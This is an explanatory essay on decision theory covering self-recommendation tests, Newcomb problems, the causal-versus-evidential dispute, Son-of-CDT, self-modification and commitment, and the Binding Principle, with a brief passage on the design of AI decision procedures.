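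Pettigrew changes the set-up so that the agent will face a single decision problem but doesn't know which one. This is meant to avoid two weaknesses in the usual arguments against theories such as Maximin. Those arguments describe one sequence of choices in which the theory is certain to lose, but the theory may do well enough elsewhere to make up for it. Some philosophers also treat an agent's successive decisions as made by different selves, so they don't think a loss that no single self chose is irrational. Decision theories are meant to weigh good results in some situations against bad results in others, so Pettigrew has the agent use the theory under examination to weigh them.

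### A test with two problems

The options in Pettigrew's test are decision theories. A state specifies which problem the agent will face, the facts that determine how each option in that problem turns out, and which option the agent would pick if its theory permitted more than one. A theory's utility in a state is the utility, in that state, of the option the agent would pick using that theory.

Suppose the agent is equally likely to face either of two problems. In Problem A, it can take 1 unit of utility for sure, or gamble on getting 3 units if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. In Problem B, it can take either 3 units or 2 units, both for sure. Its credence in rain is 1/2, whichever problem comes up, so there are four equally likely states. Expected utility theory prescribes gambling in Problem A, because the gamble's expected utility is 1.5, which is more than 1, and taking the 3 units in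 Problem B. The alternatives are the three other combinations of choices.

| Choices in A and B | A, rain | A, dry | B, rain | B, dry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble; take 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Sure unit; take 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Gamble; take 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Sure unit; take 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

The top row contains the choices that expected utility theory makes, and it has the highest expected utility. The theory therefore recommends itself. This is no accident of the numbers, as we can see by writing the value of a theory *T* as

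$$\text{Value}(T) = \sum_D \mu(D) \sum_s P(s)\, u(T(D), s)$$

Here *D* is a problem the agent might face, *μ*(*D*) is the probability of facing it, and *T*(*D*) is the option *T* picks there. The inner sum is the expected utility of that option. Expected utility theory always picks an option that maximizes this sum, so no rival can have a larger inner sum in any problem, or a larger average over the problems. Pettigrew proves the result for all two-option problems on two states with payoffs between fixed limits, and it holds whatever probabilities the agent assigns to the problems, the states and the ways of breaking ties.

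The proof assumes that the value of a mixture of problems is the average of their separate values, and that *P*(*s*) is the same for every theory. Several well-known rivals of expected utility theory violate the first assumption, and in Newcomb problems *P*(*s*) varies with the theory.

### Rivals that recommend something else

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory lets an agent give extra weight to bad outcomes. The agent starts with an option's worst payoff and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function *R* of the probability of doing at least that well. This is ordinary expected utility if *R*(*p*) = *p*, but if *R*(*p*) = *p*², the agent is cautious. It values the gamble in Problem A at 0 + 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so it takes the sure unit.

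Now let this cautious agent choose a theory before it knows which problem it will face. Taking the sure unit in A and 3 units in B guarantees 1 unit, with an even chance of 2 more. Gambling in A and taking 3 units in B guarantees nothing, but gives a 3/4 chance of 3 units. The agent values these at

$$1 + 0.5^2 \times 2 = 1.5$$

$$0 + 0.75^2 \times 3 = 1.6875$$

The agent would rather be an expected utility maximiser than follow its own theory. The possibility of facing Problem B raises the chance of getting 3 units from 1/2 to 3/4, and squaring reduces 3/4 proportionally less than it reduces 1/2. The gamble that looked too risky on its own therefore looks acceptable as part of the larger prospect. An agent certain to face Problem A would have no such reason to switch.

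Pettigrew's calculations assume that the agent has a credence of 0.3 in one of two states and considers every two-option problem with payoffs between 0 and 1 equally likely. An agent that squares its probabilities then prefers exponents between about 1.2 and 2 to its own, so it would like to be less cautious. But it doesn't prefer expected utility theory, which has an exponent of 1. A risk-seeking agent with an exponent of 0.5 does prefer expected utility theory to its own. Pettigrew found that the theory failed the test for every exponent he tried between 0.5 and 2, apart from 1, but he has no proof covering all risk functions.

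These agents don't always want to become more moderate. The agent with an exponent of 2 prefers 2.1 under some assumptions about the price at which it will be offered a bet. In the later version of the work, Pettigrew and colleagues say that theories accommodating risk undermine themselves for *some* ways of being uncertain about future decisions. A defender of risk-weighting can call those expectations unusual, but the uniform spread of problems in Pettigrew's main calculations is not especially contrived.

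Most theories for imprecise credences also fail. These theories represent an agent's beliefs by a set of probabilities, such as everything from 1/4 to 3/4, so they need a rule for cases where those probabilities favor different options. One popular rule, E-Admissibility, forbids an option only if, under each probability in the set, some alternative has higher expected utility. Consider an agent with that set of credences in a tennis player's victory, who will be offered a bet that pays 1 unit if the player wins. The bet's price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. At prices between 1/4 and 3/4, E-Admissibility permits both buying and refusing, and we can suppose the agent tosses a coin.

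A rival rule maximises expected utility using the midpoint of the set, 1/2, so it buys at every price below 1/2 and refuses above it. Over the disputed range of prices, both rules buy half the time, but the midpoint rule pays 0.375 on average when it buys, while the coin-tossing agent pays 0.5. This saving doesn't depend on how likely the player is to win, so the midpoint rule has higher expected utility under every probability in the set, and E-Admissibility therefore doesn't permit an agent to choose E-Admissibility as its decision rule.

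Of the six rules for imprecise credences that Pettigrew examines, only the midpoint rule always passes. Few defenders of imprecise credences like it, because an agent that uses it behaves exactly as if its credences were precise. Maximality is a close relative of E-Admissibility that forbids an option only if a single alternative beats it according to every probability function in the set. In one of Pettigrew's examples with three options, Maximality ranks E-Admissibility above itself, and both rank the midpoint rule higher still.

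### Whether a theory that fails can be correct

Pettigrew argues that no self-undermining theory can be correct. A correct theory permits exactly the options that are rationally permissible. A self-undermining theory does not permit its own use, so if it were correct, using it would be irrational. This contradicts Pettigrew's premise that rationality always permits an ideal agent to choose by the correct theory.

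Passing this test doesn't support a theory, since even the rule that permits everything passes, and Pettigrew uses the test only to eliminate candidates. A bad theory might also pass for reasons other than permissiveness. Pettigrew strengthens Maximin so that it also forbids any option that is never better than some alternative and is worse in at least one state, and this stricter rule still passes. Global Dominance, a very lenient rule for imprecise credences, can fail. Expected utility theory and the strengthened Maximin both pass but disagree about Problem A, so at least one of them is wrong about what an agent with a credence of 1/2 in rain should do.

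The weak point in the argument is the claim that using a correct theory is always permissible. One might object that a theory could be correct but too complicated for anyone to apply. Pettigrew answers that his test assumes an agent who uses a theory will in fact pick an option the theory permits. That assumption rules out mistakes in applying the theory, but using a theory can make the agent worse off even if they apply it perfectly. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, by Arvid Sjölander, gives the example of a theory that makes people excessively introspective and so less happy, whatever they choose.

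Suppose a theory gives the right answer to every ordinary decision but makes its users worry, which lowers their utility by 5 units. A cruder theory gives slightly worse answers but causes no worry. To answer correctly which theory to use, the correct theory has to count the 5 units, and it may then recommend the cruder one, in which case it would undermine itself because it was correct. Pettigrew's set-up excludes this case by making a theory's utility depend only on the options it picks. His argument therefore requires a form of the fairness assumption.

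Meacham describes other cases in which failing the test is harmless. An agent may know that a coin landed heads and that she will forget this before she can bet on it. She would do better to adopt the rule "always bet on heads" than to follow evidential decision theory later without that knowledge. Someone who expects her values to change has a similar reason to commit to a rule. So does an alcoholic who would enjoy an evening at a bar without drinking but expects to drink if she goes. Meacham therefore applies the test only to agents who expect to revise their beliefs by the standard Bayesian rule, to keep the same values, and almost certainly to follow the theory they adopt.

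Some of these exceptions concern human limitations. *Rationality, preference satisfaction and anomalous intentions* rejects the common charge that people who follow rational choice theory satisfy their preferences less well than they would under another theory. It also distinguishes real people from ideal agents, who can form and revise intentions instantly and without mental effort. Pettigrew's claim is about ideal agents, so he can set aside worry and forgetfulness. He can't set aside predictors, because a predictor can make even an ideal agent worse off for using a theory.

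### What a predictor changes

Suppose the agent is certain to face Newcomb's problem and must choose between a theory that takes one box and a theory that takes both. If the probability *q* that the opaque box is full is the same under either theory, the proof works as before. The two-boxing theory picks the better option in the only problem the agent will face, and it is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is.

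But the predictor forecasts what the agent will choose, so the probability of a full box may depend on which theory the agent adopts. We then have to replace *P*(*s*) in the formula with a probability that varies with the theory:

$$\text{Value}(T) = \sum_D \mu(D) \sum_s P_T(s)\, u(T(D), s)$$

If the predictor's 99% accuracy carries over to theories, the theories get the values EDT gave the two acts, $990,000 and $11,000. Taking both boxes is still better by $1,000 for any fixed probability of a full box, but the proof no longer works because the test now compares the two theories under different probabilities.

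The result depends on whether we interpret *P*<sub>T</sub> evidentially or causally, which is the division between EDT and CDT applied to theories instead of acts. On the evidential reading, *P*<sub>T</sub> is the probability of each state conditional on the agent's adopting *T*, so any correlation between the theory and the prediction affects it. On the causal reading, it reflects only what adopting *T* would bring about.

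Both readings can give the same answer. If the agent adopts a theory before the predictor examines it, its choice of theory can cause the prediction, and the one-boxing theory is better by $979,000 on both readings. The readings disagree in a version Meacham describes, in which the predictor makes her forecast before the agent is born. The agent's choice of theory cannot influence that forecast, so on the causal reading the two-boxing theory is better by $1,000. On the evidential reading, the one-boxing theory may still be better by $979,000, because adopting it is evidence that the predictor expected one-boxing.

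The causal and evidential versions of expected utility theory therefore need to be examined separately to see whether they recommend themselves in Newcomb problems. Meacham finds that each fails in at least one case. A causal theorist who thinks that two-boxing is the correct act, but that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box, will also reject Pettigrew's claim that it is always permissible to use a correct theory.

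### Imposing a theory on a population

Sjölander judges decision theories from outside. He imagines a policy-maker who can make everyone in a population follow a particular theory, perhaps through education, and who wants to know which theory would produce the highest average utility. He measures a theory *d* by the average utility that would result from imposing it, written *E*(*U*(*d*)).

Sjölander's theorems assume that the relevant beliefs are correct and that a theory affects payoffs only through acts. The relevant beliefs are those about whatever the theory tells people to maximise. An evidential agent must know the average utility of people who perform each act, and a causal agent must know the average utility that would result if everyone performed it. These averages are the same for the whole population, so everybody who follows evidential theory performs the same act, and so does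 everybody who follows causal theory. Sjölander then adds the second assumption and proves that causal theory does at least as well as any theory that prescribes one act for everyone, including evidential theory.

His optimality theorem is that, under the same two assumptions, no theory does better than a third one, which he calls personal decision theory. Under it, each agent chooses the act that gives her the most utility, instead of the act with the highest average utility across the population. Suppose 60% of people get 1 unit of utility only if they smoke, and the other 40% get 1 unit only if they don't. Under causal theory, as Sjölander defines it, everyone smokes, and the average is 0.6. Under personal theory, each person does what suits her, and the average is 1.

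That theorem requires very strong beliefs, because for a personal agent, having a correct model means being certain of exactly what would happen to her under each act. Unsurprisingly, someone who knows this and acts on it can't do better, as long as her theory has no other effect on her payoff. The result is much less informative about how to choose under uncertainty. It also doesn't support causal theory in Newcomb's problem, where the theory may influence the prediction directly.

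Sjölander allows for that influence by supposing that a theory might affect an agent's eye movements, body language or neural activity, all of which the predictor could observe. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-boxing prediction when the policy-maker imposes causal instead of evidential theory. With *x* for the small prize and *z* for the large one, and with evidential agents taking one box, the difference in average utility is

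$$E(U(\text{CDT})) - E(U(\text{EDT})) = x - z\Delta$$

Causal theory does better if Δ is less than *x*/*z*, which is 0.001 with the usual prizes. Δ can be this small even when the predictor is very accurate. A predictor might forecast very well from age and education because these happen to correlate with people's theories of choice. If the policy-maker then changed everyone's theory, the predictions would stay the same, so they would no longer be accurate. Δ would be zero, and each person would get $1,000 more under causal theory.

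Sjölander extends the comparison to theories that take both boxes with some probability *p*. He assumes that the chance of a two-boxing prediction depends only on *p*, and writes it as *q*(*p*). The average utility is then

$$E(U) = xp + z\,(1 - q(p))$$

A small increase in *p* gains *x* per unit of added probability and loses *z* times the rate at which *q* rises. If that rate is always below *x*/*z*, it is best always to take both boxes, and if it is always above *x*/*z*, to take only one. Sjölander says that in cases between these extremes, the best theory randomises at the point where the rate equals *x*/*z*. That is correct if *q* rises faster and faster as *p* increases, but not in general.

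For example, suppose the predictor runs two independent simulations of the agent and predicts two-boxing only if both simulated agents take both boxes. Then *q*(*p*) = *p*², and the best policy is to take both boxes with probability 0.0005. This policy is worth $1,000,000.25, 25 cents more than always taking one box. If the predictor instead predicts two-boxing when *either* simulated agent takes both boxes, the rate equals *x*/*z* at a probability of 0.9995. An agent that randomises with that probability gets $999.75 on average, the lowest of any policy, while always taking one box would get it $1,000,000.

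Sjölander recognises that the right measure depends on our perspective. A policy-maker who asks what would happen if she imposed a theory is asking a causal question. An evidential theorist might prefer to compare the average utilities of people who already follow each theory. With the predictor that relies on age and education, this comparison can favour evidential theory even though imposing it on everyone would make them poorer. The disagreement about causation and evidence remains when an outside observer asks the question instead of the agent.

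### Advice for a decision or a design for an agent

Abram Demski, who worked on *Understanding Trust*, proposes a different way to judge theories from outside in his essay *Coherent care* (2026). He contrasts two views of what decision theory is for. On the advice view, someone already has certain beliefs and available acts, and the theory tells her what to do. Demski calls this combination of beliefs and acts a decision-point. On the design view, we are choosing a procedure to build into an agent, and we want one that performs well across a wide range of problems.

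The design view needs a richer definition of a decision problem. Demski defines it as a possibly random function that takes a decision procedure and returns what happens, including the utility. The result can depend on what the procedure would do at several decision-points, including hypothetical ones. It can't depend on the procedure's source code, so two procedures that always make the same choices get the same results.

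Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes shows how designing a decision procedure differs from advising an agent. An adviser considers the choice when the agent can already see the million, so taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. A designer has to start earlier, when the predictor works out what the procedure would do on seeing the million. The designer therefore compares $1,000,000 for a procedure that would take one box with at most $1,000 for one that would take both.

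Demski uses his definition to identify problems in which we can't consistently place a given procedure. In the medical story, a gene causes both smoking and cancer, and the risk of cancer is 25% among smokers and 10% among others. A causal agent with a slight preference for smoking will smoke whether or not it has the gene, so its smoking is no evidence about the gene. If half the population is at high risk (30%) and half at low risk (5%), the agent's risk is 17.5%. An agent that knows how it chooses can't believe that the 25% figure applies to it. Demski thinks it unfair to give an agent false beliefs about a problem and then criticise its answer, so he asks that its beliefs be calibrated, meaning that they match the actual probabilities in the problem when the agent uses that procedure.

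He defines calibration in two ways. Under *observation calibration*, the agent's beliefs after an observation must match the true probabilities given that observation, unless the observation has zero probability. Under *subjective-state calibration*, its beliefs must be accurate across all the occasions on which it has them, including those that occur only in a predictor's simulation.

The definitions give different results when the boxes are clear. An agent that would take both never really sees a full box, but the predictor still has to consider what the agent would do if it saw one. Observation calibration allows this because an observation that never occurs doesn't restrict beliefs, but subjective-state calibration doesn't, because the simulated agent would be certain that the box holds a million when it doesn't. Demski can restore calibration by letting the agent believe only that it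 *seems* to see a full box. The agent then has to consider that it might be the simulated agent, and that its choice might determine whether the real box is filled.

Demski says that observation calibration favours updateless theory and that subjective-state calibration favours updateful procedures. He leans towards observation calibration because it seems to cover more problems, but he can imagine coming to think that the two are equally general. The choice matters because, if we accept observation calibration and judge procedures by their average performance, updateless theory is optimal in each observation-calibrated problem for which the agent has the right prior.

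Calibration also creates a technical problem for evidential theory. A perfectly calibrated agent gives probability zero to acts it will not perform, and the standard formula for conditional probability is undefined for those acts. Demski suggests assuming that every act has a tiny chance of occurring by mistake, or requiring calibration only for beliefs about things other than the agent's acts.

David Lewis objected to a similar restriction in his defence of causal decision theory. He accepted that a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge might never face a Newcomb problem, but thought we could still ask what a partly rational agent should do. Demski sees this as a natural question for an adviser. A designer has less reason to ask it, since nobody builds flaws into an agent on purpose. But he admits that real agents can be badly mistaken and that Bayesian updating doesn't guarantee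 they will eventually become calibrated. He would eventually like to replace the requirement with results about what agents can learn.

Demski rejects the compromise that causal and updateless theorists are answering different questions because advice concerns acts and design concerns policies. He thinks of an agent as a collection of parts and decisions that serve shared purposes, and says that good advice shouldn't set them against each other. In the clear-box problem, an agent that beforehand wants to be a one-boxer but takes both boxes when it sees the million is in conflict with itself. A causal theorist can agree that this conflict is unfortunate and still say that the later decision is right, because by then the agent knows the million is there.

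## Whether causal decision theory would adopt itself

CDT judges adopting a procedure by its effects, including those on predictions not yet made. An agent that expects several Newcomb problems may face some predictors who have already examined it and others who have not.

### One prediction before the change and one after

Suppose an agent follows CDT until time *t*, when it can choose the procedure it will use for all later decisions. After *t* it will face two Newcomb problems with the usual prizes. In the early problem, the predictor examined the agent and set the contents of the opaque box before *t*. In the late problem, another predictor will examine the agent after *t* and predict its choice from its new procedure. Both predictors are right 99% of the time, so the early one usually foresaw what the agent would do at *t* and afterwards.

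Let *q* be the agent's credence at *t* that the early opaque box is full. Nothing the agent does now can affect that box, so CDT uses the same *q* for every procedure. But the new procedure will cause the late prediction, so the late box will be full with probability 0.99 if the procedure takes one box in the late problem and 0.01 if it takes both.

| Early problem | Late problem | Value under CDT at *t* | Average winnings of such agents |
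|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | 1,000,000*q* + 990,000 | $1,980,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | 1,000,000*q* + 11,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | 1,000,000*q* + 991,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | 1,000,000*q* + 12,000 | $22,000 |

Whatever *q* is, CDT recommends the procedure that takes both boxes in the early problem and one box in the late problem. An agent that knows it will choose this procedure has a *q* of 0.01, so it expects $1,001,000. It also knows that agents who take one box in both problems average $1,980,000. It still won't copy them, because it calculates that one-boxing in the early problem would cost it $1,000 without changing what is in the box.

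Keeping CDT means taking both boxes in both problems, which by CDT's own standard is worth $979,000 less than following the recommended procedure. CDT therefore fails even the weak form of self-ratification. The agent would pay up to $979,000 to change how it will decide in the late problem, and up to $1,000 to keep that change from applying to the early one.

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, calls a procedure "reflectively inconsistent" if an agent using it wishes it had a different one, and he shows that CDT is reflectively inconsistent before a Newcomb problem. He doesn't claim to know which procedure a causal agent would finally choose, since one preferable alternative is enough to show the inconsistency. The argument concerns agents who only want the money. He notes the trivial exception of an agent that values its way of thinking so highly for its own sake that no sum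 of money could persuade it to change.

### A successor with a date in it

The procedure that CDT recommends at *t* is often called Son-of-CDT. According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, an agent that modifies itself at *t* should from then on do whatever would have been best according to the causal relations as they stood at *t*. We can write this as choosing the policy *π* that maximises

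$$U_t(\pi) = \sum_k P_t(k)\, u(\pi, k)$$

Here *P*<sub>t</sub> is the agent's credence at *t*, and each *k* is a hypothesis about how outcomes depend causally on the policy it adopts then. An unmodified CDT agent recalculates at every decision and treats everything that has happened by then as fixed, whereas the successor continues to treat only what was already fixed at *t* as fixed.

A causal agent will become a one-boxer with an exception for predictions already made at *t*. One-boxing without exceptions might seem simpler, but CDT values the exception at $1,000 each time it applies. The agent knows that the early predictor will have foreseen the exception and left the box empty. It gives this no weight because its choice at *t* doesn't cause the prediction, and an agent that did give it weight would have been a one-boxer from the start.

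The successor's choice depends on the causal route from the agent to the prediction, and clock time is only a rough guide to that route. Arbital's *Son of CDT* contrasts a predictor who examines the successor with one who examined the original CDT agent and worked out what successor it would write. The successor takes one box in the first case and both in the second. It would still take both if the second predictor made her calculations and filled the box years after *t*, provided that all her information about the agent came from before *t*. If the successor builds further agents, they inherit the original date rather than using the dates they were created.

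The date depends on when the agent got the chance to modify itself. Suppose one CDT agent can modify itself on Monday and an identical one can do so on Wednesday, and a predictor examines both on Tuesday. The Monday agent takes one box and averages $990,000, while the Wednesday agent takes both and averages $11,000.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein) makes a similar point with an agent that will play a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own copy. Mutual cooperation pays each player 2, mutual defection pays each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets nothing. At time 1 the agent may modify itself, at time 2 someone copies it, at time 3 each of the two may modify itself, and at time 4 they play. At time 1, CDT recommends becoming a cooperator, because the copy will inherit the change and each will get 2 instead of 1. If the agent misses that chance, CDT recommends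 no change at time 3, because neither player can now affect the other.

The agent's preferences and the game are the same at both times. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that preferences alone don't determine which act is best, even for an agent that maximises expected utility. We also need a way to work out what would happen if the agent acted differently, and CDT's answer changes over time.

### Predictions from old source code

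Soares and Fallenstein, who are concerned with the design of AI systems, argue that anyone with a copy of an agent's original source code can create more of these early problems, so the agent may keep losing to them. They illustrate this with a case they call Retro Blackmail.

A researcher has the original code of a wealthy AI system and can reliably predict the system's behavior from it. He can release a virus that will cost him and the system $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the system will pay. After he obtains the code, but before he decides whether to release the virus, the system can turn itself into an agent that refuses to pay. If he predicted from the original code that the system would do this, he would not release the virus.

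A CDT agent does not make the change. It treats the researcher's conclusions about the original code as independent of what it does now. If he has concluded that the agent will pay, he will release the virus anyway, and refusing would increase the loss from $100 million to $150 million. If he has concluded that it won't pay, he will not release the virus, and the change makes no difference. To the agent, the change can therefore only do harm. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an agent certain that the researcher has predicted it will pay would give $49 million to prevent the change.

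The agent would also decline to protect itself before the researcher obtained the code, because he would still base his prediction on the original program. Son-of-CDT therefore pays such blackmailers too. A system that began with CDT would correct its behaviour only for later predictions and leave the rest unchanged. This counts against the suggestion that designers needn't settle on a decision theory because a capable system will correct its own.

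### From the failure to a verdict on the theory

A causal theorist can accept all of these calculations and still think that CDT is correct. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Functional Decision Theory* that it is not. They say that if it is rational to commit to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had made the commitment. They think a theory is a poor candidate for the correct account of rational choice if it tells agents to abandon it for future Newcomb problems but keep it for those already under way. They also report that two causal theorists, Burgess and Joyce, accept this description of CDT and regard the inconsistency over time as rational.

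Yudkowsky and Soares cite Frank Arntzenius for the claim that CDT advises agents to self-modify, but his own conclusions are more favorable to CDT. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) argues that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions, and that standard CDT meets this requirement while standard EDT violates it. CDT can meet the requirement and still advise self-modification. A causal agent that takes both boxes and finds one empty doesn't regret its choice, since taking only the empty box would have left it with nothing, but it may well regret being an agent that the predictor expected to take both.

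The argument against CDT also can't rely only on the fact that CDT recommends its own replacement. Yudkowsky concedes this in a case he calls the Alphabetical Box. A superintelligence will kill a parent's daughter unless the parent chooses between two labelled boxes by alphabetical order. It monitors the parent's reasoning as well as the choice, so picking the right box after weighing the consequences would not save her. A parent who maximises expected utility and can rewrite their own decision procedure should do so, and Yudkowsky would think less of a theory that advised otherwise.

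He therefore limits the test to what he calls decision-determined problems. In these, the outcome may depend on what sort of choice the agent makes in a decision it really faces, but not on its method of choosing. This is his version of the fairness assumption. Newcomb's problem qualifies if the predictor treats all methods of reaching the same choice alike. Nozick's original version doesn't, because his predictor leaves the box empty if she expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin.

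Yudkowsky describes an agent, Gloria, who knows the average payoff for each sort of choice in a decision-determined problem and makes the choice with the highest average. No agent can systematically do better than Gloria on these problems. In the example with two dates, she takes one box both times. A causal agent that could commit itself before both predictions would match her $1,980,000, so her advantage comes from problems that agents learn about too late to prepare for.

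Yudkowsky also identifies a narrower class, action-determined problems, in which outcomes depend only on acts that the agent has already performed. No agent outperforms a causal agent on these problems, and CDT recommends that the agent keep using CDT. Newcomb's problem lies outside this class because the predictor responds to a choice before the agent makes it. The argument against CDT therefore works only if a causal theorist accepts the wider class as a fair test, and the most familiar defence of CDT is that the wider class is unfair.

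### "If you're so smart, why ain't you rich?"

Gibbard and Harper answered the complaint that one-boxers end up with the money by saying that if a good predictor richly rewards irrationality, irrational people will be rich. Joyce developed this answer through two characters. Rachel takes the extra $1,000, while Irene refuses it and gets a million. Rachel admits that she would have been better off as Irene's type. She envies Irene's options but not her choice, because $1,000 was the most Rachel could get given what the predictor expected of her.

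The agent at *t* can say the same about the early problem. Its box was almost certainly empty before it could change, so the $979,000 difference between its average winnings and Gloria's was never available to it. In the late problem, it could still affect what the predictor did, and it took the opportunity. On this view, following CDT got the agent everything that was available to it.

Yudkowsky replies that Rachel envies only the choice that Irene's type makes. Anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whatever their reasons, so the predictor rewards a choice and does not penalize rational thought. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* quotes a writer, AdamBell, who once took Newcomb's problem as proof that irrationality can be beneficial. He changed his mind when he stopped asking which decision would pay best at the time and began asking which decision theory would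 pay best. Rachel can answer that these are different questions, and that she could only choose well at the time.

Meacham finds the causal theorist's answer consistent but unsatisfying, because an evidential theorist will deny that a predictably rewarded act is irrational. A more effective reply is that evidential agents also end up poor in some cases. For instance, they take both boxes when the boxes are transparent, so they rarely find a million in them.

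Arntzenius gave another case, in which evidential agents do worse than causal ones. The Yankees have a 90% chance of beating the Red Sox in each of ten games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. A causal agent ignores the prediction and always bets on the Yankees, for an expected gain of $7 over the series. An evidential agent prefers winning $2 to winning $1 if told she will win, and losing $1 to losing $2 if told she will lose. Either way she bets on the Red Sox, for an expected loss of $7 over the series.

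These cases weaken wealth as an argument for EDT over CDT, but they don't rebut the argument for a theory that does better than both, as Yudkowsky and Soares claim theirs does.

### Theories that advise against their own use

On another defence, Newcomb's problem is a fair test of which procedure to adopt, but the correct theory doesn't have to pass it. Moral philosophers call a theory self-effacing if, by its own standard, people should believe some other theory. Utilitarianism may be an example. It holds that an act is right if it produces at least as much good as any alternative, but people who consciously calculated the good in everything they did might produce less of it than people who were simply honest and kind. By utilitarian standards, they should then not think like utilitarians, but this would not make utilitarianism a false account of what makes acts right.

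The causal theorist can likewise treat CDT as a criterion for whether an act is rational, and not necessarily as a method to follow. Changing one's procedure at *t* and later taking one box are separate acts with separate effects. Changing the procedure is rational because it brings in $979,000 on average, even though it leads one to take one box later, which is irrational because it gives up $1,000.

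A critic may object that moral theories usually efface themselves because people calculate badly or lose their warmth, whereas CDT recommends a replacement even to an ideal agent. But some moral cases don't depend on human weakness. If people know that someone would break a promise whenever breaking it did slightly more good, they will be reluctant to rely on that person's promises, however well the person calculates.

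*Functional Decision Theory* discusses a similar case, Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy will rescue a person dying in the desert only if that person will pay $1,000 on reaching the city. A causal agent would not pay once it was in the city, so it probably can't get the ride. It would do much better if it could first turn itself into an agent that keeps its word.

Commitments are known to be useful in ordinary strategic situations. Yudkowsky discusses a game of Edward McClennen's in which the second player moves after seeing the first player's move. The first player's payoff is listed first.

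| | Second player shows restraint | Second player exploits |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First player plays safe | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The second player does better by exploiting whatever the first has done. The first player foresees this and plays safe, so each gets 2. If the second player could visibly commit to not exploiting the first, the first would cooperate and she would get 3. She would give up some of that gain to be able to commit, although her preferences among the outcomes never change. She wants the commitment for its effect on the other player. A causal agent wants to commit itself before a Newcomb prediction for the same reason, and the causal theorist sees no more inconsistency in one case than the other.

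Yudkowsky answers that a Newcomb predictor doesn't need to see a commitment, because she can foresee that someone will choose one box on the spot as reliably as if they had resolved to do so long before. Both agents receive the same payoff, so anything an agent spends on a commitment is wasted if it would take one box anyway. The causal theorist replies that the committed agent caused the box to be full, while the other merely received a full box. This reply relies on the causal standard it is defending, but Yudkowsky likewise assumes that only the payoff matters, and he acknowledges that this is close to the original disagreement.

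Some of the dispute concerns the word "rational". Yudkowsky and Soares want to reserve it for procedures that the best theory endorses, while the self-effacing causal theorist applies it to individual acts. Both could recommend the same procedure for the late problem and describe it differently. They would still disagree about the early problem, because taking two boxes there follows from both the causal criterion and the procedure it recommends.

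### When the boxes are already filled

The causal theorist's most direct defence is that, once the prediction has been made, taking one box leaves the agent worse off than taking both. Yudkowsky suggests imagining that the opaque box has no back, so a friend on the other side can see whether it holds the million. Whatever the friend sees, she knows the agent would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

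Arif Ahmed has tried to turn this defence against CDT. Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* sets out the principle behind it, that an agent should not choose an act if it knows that some identifiable alternative would leave it better off. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a similar one for sequences, that an agent should not make a series of choices if it knows in advance that another identifiable series would leave it better off. CDT violates the sequential principle in Newcomb insurance, where an agent chooses its boxes and then bets on the predictor's accuracy. Ahmed concludes that the original principle has no motivation left.

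A causal theorist can resist the extension, because an agent that makes its choices one at a time never has the option of choosing a whole series. If it could commit itself to a series at the start, it would follow CDT by picking the one with the best effects. On this view, the agent does badly because it cannot bind itself, rather than because its decision theory is wrong.

### The Binding Principle

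Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended standard decision theory in this way in 2004, using a case with no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. She values the whole apple at 1 and each piece in proportion to its size. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, an outcome she values at −10.

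At each offer, Eve believes that taking this one piece won't affect whether she accepts infinitely many others, so taking it is better whatever else she does. She takes every piece and ends up with −9. If she had stopped after a hundred pieces, she would have had almost the whole apple and stayed in Eden. Meacham uses this case to show that CDT can fail to recommend itself.

Arntzenius and his co-authors blame Eve's inability to bind herself. Meacham states the assumption behind their defence as the Binding Principle: a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. An agent who can bind herself has an extra option for each possible plan, which leads straight to the outcome that plan would have produced. This is different from willpower, since an Eve with perfect willpower who followed CDT at every step would still take every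 piece.

The principle would excuse many of CDT's failures. If Eve could bind herself, she would commit to a finite number of pieces. Meacham concludes that CDT and EDT both recommend themselves to agents who can bind themselves. In the example with two dates, a causal agent can use the opportunity at *t* to bind itself for the late problem. An agent that never gets the opportunity loses money, but under the principle its theory is not at fault.

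The principle would also excuse dithering. In a version of Death in Damascus that Meacham takes from Reed Richter, the man begins halfway between the two cities and chooses his direction one step at a time. As he nears one city, he becomes more confident that Death is waiting there, so he turns back. He wastes four hours in the desert before nightfall forces him into the nearer city. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city at the start and walk there.

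Binding does not help a causal agent with predictions already made, such as Meacham's forecast from before the agent's birth. An evidential agent benefits more. It would bind itself to taking one box before seeing the contents of transparent boxes, and to betting on the Yankees before hearing the predictor's announcements. Under the Binding Principle, therefore, EDT's losses in the cases that causal theorists use to answer "why ain't you rich?" do not count against EDT, but the original complaint against CDT still applies.

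Meacham rejects the principle because giving an agent extra options changes the decision problem. Eve would have been safe if she could have bound herself, but that would have been a different situation. He points out that omniscience would also help her, but nobody thinks we can ignore a theory's bad results for agents who aren't omniscient. He makes the same objection to defending CDT in Death in Damascus by giving the man a coin to toss.

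He does accept a weaker principle, that a theory isn't at fault for a result that no theory could avoid without binding. This doesn't help CDT, because some theories do avoid the disaster. His own example, cohesive decision theory, tells an agent to do what it would have bound itself to do, judged by its initial credences. An agent can follow it without the power to bind itself or any advance planning, and may stop taking pieces of the apple.

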